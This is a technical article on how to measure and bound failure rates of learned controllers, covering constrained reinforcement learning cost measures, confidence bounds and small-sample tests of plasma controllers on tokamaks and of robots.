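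After He and colleagues retrained the policy on dangerous terrain and let the program switch between the old and new versions, the estimated rate fell to 1.47 in 10,000. The new system succeeded in 681 matched runs where the original had failed, but failed in 335 where the original had succeeded. Chance may explain some of these new failures, but they are still a reason to be cautious about predicting a policy's failures from an earlier version's. He and colleagues used the same risk predictor to select the training terrain, switch between policies and design the test, so all three could miss a danger that the predictor overlooks.

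He and colleagues also tested a real robot arm, which had to put a banana on a plate. In 50 weighted trials, the estimated failure rate fell from 11.2% (95% interval 6.2 to 16.7%) to 3.7% (1.3 to 6.6%). Because the weights were so unequal, they put the effective sample size at only about 12.

None of these estimates comes with a guarantee like the Clopper–Pearson bound, which does not apply to weighted failures. Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, derived a bound that does. They draw a fixed share of the test cases from normal conditions, so that no weight can exceed a known maximum W. With confidence 1 − β, the true failure rate is then at most

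Z̄ + √( 2V × ln(2/β) / N ) + 7 × W × ln(2/β) / (3(N − 1))

where Z̄ is the weighted failure rate in N runs and V is the variance of the weighted outcomes.

When failures are very rare, this guarantee requires more episodes than an ordinary test. W is at least 1, so at 95% confidence the last term alone is at least 8.6/N, nearly three times the 3/N bound from an ordinary test without failures. The new bound can be lower than Clopper–Pearson only if an ordinary test of the same length would typically have about 20 or more failures. For the 2018 humanoid, that would take about 2 million episodes. Failures were common enough in Dietrich and colleagues' test with a simulated quadrotor, at about 1.37%. After a million runs, their bound was 1.38% and the ordinary bound was 1.43%.

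### What no bound covers

All of these bounds require independent episodes, and the zero-failure and Clopper–Pearson bounds also require a constant probability of failure, as O'Reilly's *Case Summary* of the 3/n rule points out. Thirty tokamak shots on one day share a wall condition and sensor calibration. If these happen to be favourable, all 30 may succeed for that reason. A paper by He and colleagues gives the standard formula for this effect: the average of N outcomes with average correlation ρ has (1 + (N − 1)ρ)/N times the variance of a single outcome. With a correlation of only 0.1, an average over 300 episodes is about as precise as one over ten independent episodes.

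The engineer must also choose the number of episodes before the test starts. If they start again after every failure until they get 299 episodes in a row without one, a controller that fails in 1% of episodes will eventually pass. If they retrain the policy after a failure, the earlier episodes are evidence only about the old policy.

More episodes don't help if the simulator cannot produce the real failure. Dietrich and colleagues used a set of starting distances and speeds from which a car braking at 8 m/s² should always be able to stop in time. When they simulated weaker braking of 3 m/s², the car crashed from 0.845% of those starts. If the simulator had kept the 8 m/s² brakes, 10,000 episodes would all have succeeded and given an upper bound of 0.03% on the crash rate, about 28 times lower than the rate with the weaker brakes. A search for failures in that simulator would also have found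 none.

The bound applies only to the mixture of conditions in the test. Controller A fails in about 1% of episodes if the three levels of perturbation are equally common, but in 2% if the machine always runs at the high level. If engineers can show that no condition is more than five times as common on the real machine as in the test, the real failure rate is at most five times the bound.

That calculation applies only to conditions that the test included. *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2024) reports tests of a policy that folds shirts with two real robot arms. The policy succeeded in 13 of 20 attempts from four starting positions. After someone reorganised the laboratory, it failed all eight attempts from the same positions.

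## How are failures and constraint violations counted?

A failure rate depends on what the tester counts as a failure. A fall is easy to recognise, but many limits on real equipment are less clear-cut. A motor can run slightly too hot for a long time or far too hot for an instant. Researchers who study such limits usually record a *cost* separately from the reward, such as one point for each time step when the controller breaks a limit.

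### A budget for the average cost

The standard model for this is the *constrained Markov decision process*. It adds a cost function and a budget d to the ordinary model of a reinforcement learning task. If cₜ is the cost at step t, an episode costs C = c₁ + c₂ + … + c_T, and the aim is to

maximise E[R] subject to E[C] ≤ d

Safety-Gymnasium, a widely used set of simulated tasks, counts violations at each step. A robot that drives past hazards gets one point per step for each kind of violation, and a running robot gets one point for each step above a speed limit. Tetteh and Fleming use a budget of 25 points for a whole episode of up to 1,000 steps.

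Many training methods enforce the budget by maximising E[R] − λ × (E[C] − d). They raise the weight λ while the average cost is over budget and lower it otherwise. PPO-Lagrangian and TRPO-Lagrangian add this term to PPO and TRPO, two standard methods that do not use cost. The adjustment to λ depends only on the average cost, so a policy that slightly exceeds the limit in every episode and one that far exceeds it in a few get the same adjustment if their average costs are equal.

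Some methods come with a guarantee that holds "with high probability". *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − 2δ over the learning process, every policy the program runs while learning has an *expected* cost within the budget, but it does not limit the cost of a single episode.

A very low limit on the average number of unsafe steps per episode does limit how often violations occur. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* uses this to turn a limit on the probability of a violation into a limit on the average. Suppose at most 1% of episodes may contain an unsafe step. Each unsafe episode adds at least one unsafe step to the total, so keeping the average at or below 0.01 is enough. But a controller can meet the 1% limit and still exceed this average. If it enters an unsafe state in only 0.1% of episodes but stays there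 for 50 steps each time, it averages 0.05 unsafe steps per episode, five times the limit.

Good results can also cancel bad ones in an average. *Beyond Slater's Condition in Online CMDPs with Stochastic and Adversarial Constraints* (2025) addresses this problem for a program that changes its policy after every episode. If one policy's expected cost is 30 over the limit and each of the next three is 10 under it, the ordinary sum of violations is zero. The paper's "positive" violation counts only the excesses, so it is 30. The same cancelling can occur when a researcher averages cost over a sweep of test conditions. If a controller's mean costs at three friction levels are 5, 10 and 50, the overall average is about 22, which is within a budget of 25 even though the controller exceeds that budget at one level.

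### One average cost, three kinds of damage

In an invented example, three controllers each run 100 episodes of 1,000 steps on a machine whose motor has a temperature limit. The cost is one point per step above the limit, and the budget is 25. Controller C runs the motor one degree too hot for 20 steps in every episode. Controller D stays within the limit in 95 episodes but runs the motor one degree too hot for 400 steps in each of the other five. Controller E does the same as D, except that it runs the motor 30 degrees too hot.

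| Measure | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean cost per episode | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Share of time steps in violation | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| Share of episodes over budget | 0% | 5% | 5% |
| CVaR of cost, α = 5% | 20 | 400 | 400 |
| Peak above the limit | 1 degree | 1 degree | 30 degrees |
| Average episode of the first violation | 1st | 20th | 20th |

All three controllers satisfy the constraint on mean cost. The share of violating time steps adds no information here, because it is the mean cost divided by the length of an episode. Which controller is worst depends on which of the remaining measures is used. C breaks the limit soonest, but D and E go over budget more often. On these measures, D and E differ only in their peak.

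The right measure depends on how the damage happens. If insulation ages in proportion to the time it spends above the limit, C and D do equal harm and the mean cost is a good measure. If the motor needs to cool down after a long hot spell, the share of episodes over budget matters more. If it burns out at 20 degrees above the limit, only the peak temperature matters.

Recording degrees above the limit instead of steps would also separate E (mean cost 600) from D (mean cost 20). But one step at 400 degrees over the limit would then have the same cost as 400 steps at one degree over, so the tester still needs the peak. *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly points out that a single action can be unsafe even when the policy meets its budget on average. Its method sets a cost limit for each action, based partly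 on the remaining budget and number of steps.

*Training and Evaluating Ethical Reinforcement Learning Agents on Per-Episode Distributions* (2026) sensibly treats the mean violation rate as enough when a violation in one episode can be made up for in another, as with a power or bandwidth budget. The mean can be misleading when every episode has to comply. The paper compares four training methods with similar mean returns and mean violation rates, but three of them spread their violations unevenly across episodes.

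### Choosing a route by its cost

*Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (McCarthy, Marinescu and colleagues, 2025) uses a small maze where the best route depends on the choice of measure. The short route has a cost of 2, or 20 if a guard is present. The long route always has a cost of 4 and earns less reward. The cost budget is 5.

If the guard appears in 15% of episodes, the short route's mean cost is 4.7, which satisfies a constraint on the mean. But the route exceeds the budget in 15% of episodes, and its CVaR at 5% is 20, so a constraint on CVaR requires the long route. In ten training runs, a standard method that constrains the mean always learned the short route, while McCarthy and colleagues' method, ORAC, which constrains the CVaR, always learned the long route.

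McCarthy and colleagues describe their setting of α = 5% as meeting the budget in 95% of episodes, but a limit on CVaR is stricter. If the guard appeared in 3% of episodes, the short route would be within budget 97% of the time, but its worst 5% of episodes would still average 12.8, well above the budget of 5.

As with returns, whether a policy passes can depend on the choice of α. On a driving task with a budget of 10, one set of ORAC policies had a CVaR of 8.9 at α = 50% but 12.4 at 25%.

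In another of their tests, a controller heats and cools a building during a month with occasional power cuts. Over the whole month, an older risk-averse method, WCSAC, had slightly lower costs than ORAC, both on average and in the worst 5% of episodes. But during the power cuts, ORAC broke the temperature limit in about 7% fewer time steps. Someone who cares mainly about the power cuts would prefer ORAC, but couldn't tell that from the monthly totals.

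Many robustness studies report only the mean cost and its standard deviation, which do not determine how many episodes went over budget. In *TCRL*, Xu, Yao and colleagues (2026) tested policies for simulated robots against adversaries that falsify the robot's observations. For one ordinary policy under attack, they report a cost of 20.80 ± 76.32 over 50 episodes and ten seeds. Costs cannot be negative, so a spread this large means that a few episodes were far worse than the rest. The mean and standard deviation would be roughly those reported if about 7% of episodes cost 300 and the others nothing, or if 2% cost 555 and the others 10. With a budget of 5, 7% of episodes would be over budget in the first case and 100% in the second.

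### When the hard cases drop out

Time to first failure is a natural measure for a machine that has to stop after a failure, but some trials end before anything fails. In *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019) tested a learned policy that controlled a human-like robot hand. They counted the moves the hand completed before it dropped the cube or made no progress for 128 seconds, and they handled trials without a failure by stopping them at 50 moves.

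When the number of moves is capped, the mean and median can differ widely. In a related task, turning a plain block, one older policy completed a median of 50 moves in simulation, the maximum possible. Its mean was 33.8, so the trials that ended early averaged fewer than 18 moves. On the real hand, its median was 2.

Akkaya and colleagues also tested whether the policy adapts to an unfamiliar cube and hand. In 10,000 simulated trials, they measured how long each flip of the cube took, and disturbed the system after the 10th and 30th flips. Simply averaging over all trials still running would have been misleading, because the policy is more likely to drop the cube in difficult simulations, and those trials then no longer count toward the average.

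Suppose that half of 100 simulations are easy and take 4 seconds per flip, and the other half are hard and take 8. The policy learns nothing, but it drops the cube in 25 of the hard simulations before the tenth flip. The average time per flip among the simulations still running falls from 6 seconds at the start to 5.3 at the tenth flip, so the policy seems to have improved.

To avoid this, Akkaya and colleagues averaged the times only over trials that reached 50 flips. In the invented example, this gives 5.3 seconds throughout, which correctly shows no learning. But this average still underestimates the time for all 100 simulations, because it leaves out half of the hard ones. Akkaya and colleagues therefore plotted the probability of failure at each flip beside the completion times, which alone do not show how many trials ended early.

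Akkaya and colleagues found that the policy fails more often in the first few flips and took this as a sign that it learns about the cube. But the failure rate would also fall if the policy learned nothing and the hard simulations ended first. When they drew new physical properties in the middle of a trial, some easy simulations became hard, so a jump in failures is weak evidence too. The completion times are better evidence of learning, because the next flip took longer after they wiped the policy's memory, even though the physics stayed the same.

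### When a policy stops early

A policy can also reduce its violations by doing less. If a running robot falls after 100 steps of a 1,000-step episode, it has 900 fewer steps in which to break the speed limit, so a simple count of violations makes it look safer.

A policy can satisfy every limit on cost without ever reaching the goal. McCarthy and colleagues report that WCSAC can get stuck in their maze and take neither of the two routes. A policy that does this incurs none of the costs on either route. WCSAC failed to find the long route in four of its ten training runs when the chance of a guard was 15%, and in seven when it was 10%.

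A policy can keep even the CVaR of its cost within budget and still earn a low return. Tetteh and Fleming describe a trained policy for a simulated four-legged robot whose highest-cost 10% of episodes averaged a cost of 6.1, well within the budget of 25. Its return was −628, whereas policies trained with a fixed penalty weight averaged 2,656. They therefore compare costs only between policies with similar returns.

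Dividing violations by steps completed would correct for shorter episodes, but a robot could get a low violation rate by standing still. The tester therefore also has to record whether the controller performed its task.

### Counting both kinds of failure

GS, Ravi and colleagues (2026), in *CORE-RL*, propose a test that does this. They have in mind a buyer who can run a supplier's controller but cannot inspect it. An episode counts as a failure if the controller doesn't complete the task, or if the total cost exceeds the budget, or both:

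F = 1 if the task fails or C > d, and 0 otherwise

The buyer runs 10,000 episodes at each noise setting and calculates a Clopper–Pearson upper bound on the failure rate. The bounds have 90% confidence, with a Bonferroni correction for the number of settings. The controller passes at a setting if the bound is at most 5%.

GS and colleagues tested PPO and TRPO with and without the Lagrangian cost term on three Safety-Gymnasium tasks. The cost budget was 100. The table gives the results without noise for two of the tasks, in which either a car-like robot or a simpler point robot drives to goals past hazards.

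| Task | Method | Task failed | Over budget | Either | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | PPO | 0.0% | 19.5% | 19.5% | 20.4% |
| Car | PPO-Lagrangian | 10.1% | 3.7% | 13.7% | 14.5% |
| Car | TRPO | 0.0% | 19.7% | 19.7% | 20.6% |
| Car | TRPO-Lagrangian | 1.6% | 3.0% | 4.6% | 5.1% |
| Point | PPO | 0.0% | 10.6% | 10.6% | 11.3% |
| Point | PPO-Lagrangian | 5.8% | 2.0% | 7.8% | 8.4% |
| Point | TRPO | 0.0% | 12.3% | 12.3% | 13.1% |
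| Point | TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.8% | 2.1% | 2.9% | 3.3% |

On the car task, PPO completes the task in every episode, so it would score perfectly on a test that counted only task failures. PPO-Lagrangian would pass a test that counted only budget violations, but it misses the goal in 10% of episodes. TRPO-Lagrangian has a mean cost of 29, far below the budget, but 3% of its episodes have a cost above 100.

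TRPO-Lagrangian was narrowly rejected on the car task. Its observed failure rate of 4.6% was below the 5% limit, but the upper bound was 5.1%. The policy would have passed with the same observed rate over about 16,000 episodes. With slight noise in the car's actions, the observed rate was 4.4% and the policy passed. Chance could easily explain that difference, so the results do not show that noise makes the car safer. When the true rate is close to the limit, chance can also make a map of passes and failures look patchy.

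On the third task, a four-legged robot has to run without exceeding a speed limit. GS and colleagues trained PPO-Lagrangian to keep its average cost below 25, but its cost exceeded 100 in 80% of episodes. TRPO-Lagrangian's cost never exceeded 100, and it failed in 0.8% of episodes overall. A policy trained with a cost limit therefore still needs to be tested after training.

### What noise does to each count

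The comparison between TRPO and TRPO-Lagrangian on the point task changes as noise increases. The slight noise affects only the robot's actions, and the strong noise also affects its sensing.

| | TRPO, slight noise | TRPO-Lagrangian, slight noise | TRPO, strong noise | TRPO-Lagrangian, strong noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean return | 27.0 | 21.7 | 2.5 | 1.0 |
| Task failed | 0.0% | 0.9% | 22% | 63% |
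| Over budget | 12.1% | 2.2% | 22% | 15% |
| Either | 12.1% | 3.1% | 38% | 68% |

TRPO has the higher mean return at both noise levels. TRPO-Lagrangian has a much lower combined failure rate than TRPO under slight noise, but a much higher one under strong noise. The rate is higher only because the robot fails to reach the goal more often, since TRPO-Lagrangian still exceeds the budget less often than TRPO. An operator might still prefer TRPO-Lagrangian under strong noise if a missed goal only wastes time and a collision breaks something.

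Counting only violations can make a policy look safer when it is failing more often. Without noise, the running robot's PPO policy goes over budget in 97.5% of episodes and fails the task in 16%. With moderate sensor noise, it never goes over budget but fails the task in 86% of episodes.

The combined rate doesn't fully solve this problem. It falls from 99% to 86% with faulty sensors, so the robot appears to do slightly better. The combined rate treats a speeding run and a failed run as equally bad, and the drop in speeding outweighs the rise in task failures. A tester should therefore report the speeding and task failure rates as well as the combined one.

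GS and colleagues also ran a conventional sweep of physical parameters on the car task. Changing mass and friction by up to 25% in either direction had little effect on the PPO policy, whose combined failure rate stayed between 18% and 22%. A "mild" change in the layout of the course raised that rate to 91%. For PPO-Lagrangian, the same layout change reduced the share of episodes over budget from 3.7% to 1.5% but raised task failures from 10% to 62%.

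Delaying the car's actions by five steps also reduced return without increasing failures. TRPO-Lagrangian's mean return fell by a fifth, from 23.4 to 18.6. Its combined failure rate fell slightly, from 4.6% to 4.2%, and it passed the test.

### How much depends on the budget

These results depend heavily on the budget. GS and colleagues trained the Lagrangian policies with a limit of 25 but tested them with a budget of 100, then recalculated the results for other budgets. For TRPO-Lagrangian on the car task, with small bounded disturbances to sensing and action, the upper bound on the failure rate averaged 46% with a budget of 25, 22% with 50, 5.2% with 100 and 2.3% with 250. The choice of budget therefore determines whether the same policy is unacceptable, borderline or comfortably within the limit. Unless the budget is based on what the equipment can withstand, passing the test is weak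 evidence that the controller is safe to run.

The certificates for mean return are much less useful than those for failures. For TRPO on the point task with slight action noise, the mean return is 27.0 and the Hoeffding lower bound is −273. This gap of 300 implies that GS and colleagues assumed the return had a range of 20,000. If they could have justified a range of 100, the bound would have been 25.5. The bound applies only to the mean over all episodes, although they describe it as the minimum reward the controller would receive.

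GS and colleagues trained each policy from a single seed, so their failure rates are precise for these policies but are weak evidence about the training methods.

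## What do tests on real plasmas and robots report?

GS and colleagues ran 10,000 simulated episodes at each noise setting before accepting or rejecting a policy. Tests of learned controllers on real tokamaks usually involve about ten shots. Most published results describe how closely the plasma followed its targets, and few include a count of failures.

In 2022, Degrave and colleagues showed on the TCV tokamak that policies trained in simulation could control the shape and position of a real plasma. In 2024, Seo and colleagues used reinforcement learning on the DIII-D tokamak to avoid tearing instabilities, which break up the nested magnetic surfaces that hold in the heat. By October 2026, Adishchev and colleagues could list demonstrations of magnetic control on five tokamaks. They point out that in most such studies the controller takes over a plasma already in its target configuration,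 or the program only plans a trajectory in advance.

### Nine shots on TCV

A ramp-down, the final phase of a shot, lowers the plasma's current and stored energy to a level where a disruption does little harm. Lowering the current too fast can cause a disruption, because the density a plasma can sustain falls with its current. On JET, a large European tokamak, most disruptions in a record-setting campaign happened during the ramp-down. When operators raised the current from 3 to 3.5 megaamperes, the share of shots that disrupted rose from about 20% to 50%.

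In *Learning Plasma Dynamics and Robust Rampdown Trajectories with Predict-First Experiments at TCV*, Wang, Pau and colleagues used reinforcement learning to plan ramp-downs. They trained a model of the plasma on 311 earlier ramp-downs. The model can simulate about 10,000 ramp-downs a second. They then searched for a schedule of current, shape and heating power that would quickly bring the plasma down to 40 kiloamperes and 0.5 kilojoules without crossing known stability limits. The simulated plasmas varied at random in starting state, heat loss and other properties, and the program applied the penalty for crossing a limit only if the estimated chance of crossing it exceeded 5%.

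The resulting policy depends only on time, so it is a fixed schedule. Engineers programmed it into TCV's ordinary control system, which handled the feedback.

| Shots | Schedule | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 81101, 81102 | Not optimised | Disrupted at about 80 kA and 4 kJ |
| 81635 | First optimised version | Reached the goal, then disrupted |
| 81741, 81745 | Optimised | Used to fix an old software fault |
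| 81751 | Retrained | Disrupted |
| 81830 | Retrained with gap errors | Success |
| 82875, 82876 | Retrained again | Success |
| 82877, 82878 | Retrained for a higher starting current | Success |

The experiment consisted of nine shots, starting with 81635. The main deliberate change was to the starting current, which Wang and colleagues raised from 140 to 170 kiloamperes for the last two shots. TCV had no ramp-down data for plasmas starting at the higher current. Other disturbances were unplanned. In shot 82877, the plasma lost some of its heating and already had a tearing instability when the ramp-down began, but it still ended safely.

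Shot 81751 ended in a vertical displacement event, in which the plasma accelerates up or down until it hits the wall. The gap between the plasma and the inner wall differed slightly from the plan, which made the vertical instability grow about ten times as fast. Wang and colleagues then added random gap errors to the training simulations. In shot 82875, the gap errors were similar, but the growth rate barely changed. With almost no gap error, the plasma was more stable in shot 81751 than in shot 82875, so the schedule that failed would have looked better in a test at the planned settings alone.

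Wang and colleagues compared shots by the current and stored energy that remained when the plasma ended. Counting disruptions would give less information per shot. By that count, shot 81635 was no better than the two baseline shots, although it had at most half their current and an eighth of their energy left to dump on the walls. The team chose the goal of 40 kiloamperes because, as a fraction of the 170-kiloampere starting current, it is close to what is considered harmless on ITER, the large international tokamak under construction.

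They compared the optimised shots with five earlier high-performance shots using the Mann–Whitney test, which pairs every new shot with every old one and counts how often the new one has the lower value. Without the two debugging shots, the p-values were 0.024 for current and 0.0025 for energy. These match a one-sided test in which the new shot was lower in 30 of 35 pairs for current and 34 of 35 for energy. Including the debugging shots raised the p-value for current to 0.12, so the result for current is significant only if those shots are excluded. Excluding them is defensible because a software fault had affected them.

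Wang and colleagues urge caution because the samples are small and a tokamak's behavior drifts from shot to shot, for example as the condition of its walls changes. The test cannot separate the effect of the new schedules from the effects of anything else that changed between the old and new shots.

Five successes in a row give a 95% upper bound of 45% on the failure rate. A method that failed in 20% of shots would still produce five straight successes about a third of the time. The 45% bound relies on treating the five shots as repeats of one test, but they used at least three schedules and two starting currents. The count also starts just after the last failure. For all seven shots outside the debugging, the upper bound is 52% if only shot 81751 counts as a failure and 66% if shot 81635 does too.

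### Shape control on DIII-D

Subbotin, Sorokin and colleagues (2025) tested four policies for feedback control of the plasma in two sessions on DIII-D. The policies read raw magnetic measurements and adjusted the shaping coils 4,000 times a second. To avoid disturbing other experiments, the researchers could let a policy take over near the end of a shot. The first test lasted half a second and the second three seconds, which was longer than any training episode.

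The main perturbation was heating power. One policy had trained on a plasma with only short 2-megawatt bursts of heating, and then controlled a plasma with a steady 7.5 megawatts. Its errors were larger than usual until the heating stopped.

Subbotin and colleagues also plotted shape error against plasma pressure, which rises with heating, so the plot shows how robust the policies were to changes in pressure. For the two policies from the first session, the error was below 2 centimetres at low pressure and grew as pressure rose. The policies in the second session had trained on simulations that held pressure constant within each episode, and their errors showed no such trend.

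A small error in one quantity doesn't rule out a problem in another. In the three-second test, the plasma's centre stayed on target, but its outer edge moved much closer to the wall. The policy was producing 15% less total coil current than in the reference case, and the plasma expanded.

Subbotin and colleagues calculated their summary figures from the last 100 milliseconds of control in each of 11 shots, to exclude transients. One policy had an average shape error below 1.2 centimetres in most cases. The X-point, where the magnetic field lines at the plasma's edge cross, was typically about 4 centimetres off vertically. The team does not report how many shots ended in a loss of control, and it did not run DIII-D's standard controller on the same task. The results show that the policies can control the plasma, but not that they are more reliable than the standard controller.

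*Dynamic Plasma Shape Control with Arbitrary Sensor Subsets* (Sorokin, Stokolesov and colleagues, 2026) describes a policy trained to follow changing plasma shapes with some of its sensors missing. In training, each magnetic sensor had a 30% chance of being off for the whole episode. The researchers used simulators to test the policy with random sets of sensors missing and to compare it with DIII-D's usual controller. On the machine itself, the policy carried out two shape changes, which they present as a qualitative demonstration.

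### Vertical control on EXL-50U

EXL-50U is a compact tokamak in Langfang, China. In ordinary operation, it had 95 disruptions in 251 recent discharges, or 38%, according to *Reinforcement learning for vertical position control on the EXL-50U spherical tokamak* (Xing, Ma and colleagues, 2026). Vertical displacement events accounted for 77% of the disruptions.

Xing and colleagues trained a policy to hold the plasma at the right height and compared it in simulation with two conventional controllers, with one run per controller. PID, which EXL-50U uses in daily operation, responds to the current error, its accumulated sum and its rate of change. LQR calculates the best response from a simplified linear model of the plasma. Each controller had to raise the plasma 50 millimetres, hold it there and bring it back within a quarter of a second. The error measure in the table gives more weight to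 errors late in the run.

| Controller | Time to settle | Weighted error | Coil voltage |
|---|---|---|---|
| PID | 77 ms | 6.7 | 35.7 V |
| LQR | Never | 96.1 | 37.7 V |
| LQR with accumulated error | 79 ms | 9.2 | 36.8 V |
| Learned policy | 10 ms | 14.1 | 24.4 V |
| Learned policy with accumulated error | 19 ms | 3.1 | 30.3 V |

The basic learned policy settled fastest and used the least voltage, but its weighted error was twice that of PID. Plain LQR did badly because it had no term for accumulated error, so it never corrected a constant offset. Adding that term made it perform about as well as PID. The table is therefore weak evidence that learning beats a controller designed from a model.

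On the machine, the learned policy took over for short periods in more than ten discharges and kept the plasma stable. For seven of these discharges, Xing and colleagues compared 100 milliseconds of PID control with the next 100 milliseconds under the policy. The average error was mostly between 1 and 5 millimetres for both, and the policy used less voltage in all seven. Comparing neighbouring periods of the same discharge removes most differences between discharges. But PID always went first, so a steady change in the plasma during the discharge could explain part of the gap. Alternating the order would rule this out.

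The scored period also ended before conditions became difficult. In discharge 20177, the policy kept controlling the plasma for another 100 milliseconds while the plasma current ramped down. During that time, the plasma drifted from its target and oscillated more. Xing and colleagues also tested LQR on the machine, but in a different discharge and over a longer period, so they do not rank it against the policy.

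These short periods are weak evidence about disruptions. If a discharge lasts one second and the 38% risk under ordinary control is constant throughout, ordinary control would complete ten 200-millisecond periods without a disruption about 39% of the time.

*State-Space model-enabled Reinforcement Learning for magnetic configuration control on EXL-50U* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a second EXL-50U experiment, in which a policy controlled the plasma's current and position while PID continued to handle fast vertical control. The team ran more than ten discharges but gives detailed figures for only one, which it compares with one PID discharge. During steady operation, the average error in plasma current was almost the same, at 5.9 kiloamperes for the policy and 5.8 for PID. The largest error was 32 kiloamperes for the policy and 19 for PID. The policy held the plasma's radial position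 better, with an average error of 0.5 centimetres against 1.6 for PID.

The policy had trained on a model of plasmas that rest against a solid surface called a limiter. Guo and colleagues also tested it in the divertor configuration, where the magnetic field keeps the edge of the plasma off the wall, and found that it could not fully sustain these plasmas. They don't state how many divertor discharges they ran or how many failed, though these numbers would be the most useful result for an operator.

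### A benchmark with 15 simulated episodes

Simulated tests can be as small as the hardware tests. In *From Experimental Artifacts to Solution Lineages*, Li, Murtadha and colleagues (2026) tested controllers on a simulated plasma modelled on the British tokamak MAST-U, using five scenarios with three random starts each. Each of the 15 episodes lasts up to 100 steps, or 50 milliseconds, and ends early if, for example, the plasma touches the wall or loses its current.

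AI agents designed one of the two feedback controllers in the comparison, and the other imitates MAST-U's own control system. Neither is a neural network. The table gives the 95th percentile of tracking error over all time steps, so 5% of steps have larger errors.

| Controller | Steps survived, out of 1,500 | Episodes completed, out of 15 | Error over full episodes | Error over equal lengths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
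| No feedback | 1,039 | 4 | 4.89 | 4.89 |
| MAST-U style | 1,222 | 11 | 4.42 | 2.99 |
| Designed by AI agents | 1,264 | 10 | 4.65 | 2.86 |

The agents' controller lasts for more steps but completes fewer episodes. The ranking on tracking error also depends on how the researchers calculate the error. A controller that sustains a failing plasma for longer accumulates more steps with large errors. Li and colleagues therefore also calculate the error with each episode cut to the length that the plasma lasted without feedback. On that measure, both controllers reduce the error by about 40%, whereas over full episodes they seem to reduce it hardly at all.

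These rankings are based on 15 episodes, so they are weak evidence about reliability. The two controllers failed in 4 and 5 episodes, and the 95% intervals for their failure rates are 8–55% and 12–62%. Both received the simulator's true values instead of noisy measurements. None of the three met the benchmark's own standard for acceptable control.

Controllers with the same completion rate can also fail at very different times. Shi, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *From Forecasting to Feedback*, tested policies in a simulator of EXL-50U under six conditions. Three policies each completed five of the six runs. In the sixth, one policy lasted for 94% of the full run, another for 68% and the third for 43%. Shi and colleagues calculate tracking errors only from completed runs, since failed runs of different lengths are not comparable.

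They also trained policies with random disturbances added to their commands, a common way to make a policy more robust. These policies completed 5 of 24 runs, compared with 19 of 24 for policies trained without the disturbances. Each setting had only one policy, so the poor result may be due to the particular noise they used. On TCV, by contrast, the researchers added an error they had measured on the machine.

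A larger simulated test can also show where failures occur. In 1,024 simulated start-ups of EAST, Adishchev and colleagues found that the controller kept the plasma in the intended configuration to the end in about 74% of runs with target currents below 300 kiloamperes, but only 28% of runs above that. Ten shots spread over the same range would include about three above 300 kiloamperes. The researchers suspect that many of the high-current targets cannot be reached without extra heating, so some of these failures may be due to the targets rather than the controller.

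### Robots and drift between sessions

Robot researchers usually report a success rate, because a person can often reset the robot soon after a failure. Zeng and Dixit's trials with a four-legged robot, for instance, had success rates between 30 and 100%. When failures are that common, 15 or 20 trials are enough to observe them.

A success rate per trial depends on how long each trial lasts. Suppose a walking robot has an 85% chance of staying upright for 80 seconds and is equally likely to fall at any moment. Its chance of walking for an hour without a fall is 0.85⁴⁵, or less than 1 in 1,000. Falls per hour are easier to compare between studies. The 3/n rule also applies to them, so one hour without a fall gives a 95% upper bound of about three falls per hour.

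Kress-Gazit and colleagues show how much a success rate can depend on how people run the trials. On their shirt-folding task, two policies succeeded in 72% and 80% of trials. Both always succeeded from three of the five starting positions and mostly failed from a fourth. Using easier starts for one policy than for the other would have made the comparison meaningless. The researchers recommend using the same starting positions for every policy and alternating the policies within a session, without telling the evaluator which one is running.

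They also recommend recording how far the robot gets. One of their pancake-serving policies succeeded in only 4 of 23 trials, but it picked up both spatulas and flipped the pancake in all 23. It usually failed at the next step, lifting the pancake, so an engineer would know to work on that step.

In the shirt-folding test, all eight trials after the laboratory's reorganisation failed, which was enough to detect drift. If the policy's success rate had not changed, the chance of this would have been only about 0.2%. Tokamaks drift too, so a controller's failure rate in one session may not apply to the next.

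### What ten shots can establish

The table gives the upper bound on the probability of failure that each tokamak experiment would support if every counted run had succeeded and the runs were independent repeats of the same test.

| Experiment | Runs counted | Failures reported | 95% upper bound with no failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| TCV ramp-down | 5 shots after the last failure | 0 | 45% |
| DIII-D, fixed shape | 11 scored shots | Not reported | 24% |
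| DIII-D, changing shape | 2 manoeuvres | Not reported | 78% |
| EXL-50U, vertical position | At least 11 short periods | 0 | 24% |
| EXL-50U, current and position | At least 11 discharges | Some, number not reported | None |

These experiments show that policies trained in simulation can run a real plasma, which was in doubt before 2022. They have also revealed specific weaknesses, such as the sensitivity to gap errors on TCV and the loss of accuracy during the current ramp-down on EXL-50U. A single shot can reveal such a weakness if the instruments record what happened, but none of these experiments can show that a controller rarely fails.

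A small test can also show a large improvement over a poor starting point. If 38% of a controller's discharges ended in disruption, as on EXL-50U, the chance of seven in a row without a disruption would be less than 4%. Seven disruption-free discharges under a new controller would therefore be good evidence of progress, if the controller ran each one from start to finish.

Evidence of a low failure rate is more likely to come from routine use than from special experiments. If a learned controller ran 251 full discharges, the number in the EXL-50U count, without a disruption, the upper bound on its failure rate would be 1.2%. For that bound to hold, operators would have to log every failure and keep the policy unchanged.

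## How many failures can the equipment tolerate?

An upper bound of 1.2% on the failure rate would be excellent for a small walking robot but slightly too high for ITER at full power. Suppose a small robot falls in 2% of its runs, each run lasts 80 seconds, and someone needs 30 seconds to stand it up again. In 100 runs, it falls twice on average and loses one minute out of more than two hours. Even if it fell in half its runs, it would lose only 25 minutes. A heavier robot can break a joint or injure someone when it falls, so its operators have to tolerate fewer falls. On a large tokamak, one severe disruption can cause a water leak that is slow and expensive to repair.

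### From a failure rate to a campaign

Operators need to know how many failures to expect over a whole campaign. If each run fails independently with probability p, then in N runs

expected failures = N × p

chance of at least one failure = 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

For controller A, a campaign of 100 runs gives the following results.

| Perturbation | Failure rate | Expected failures | Chance of at least one | Chance of three or more |
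|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.1% | 0.1 | 10% | 0.02% |
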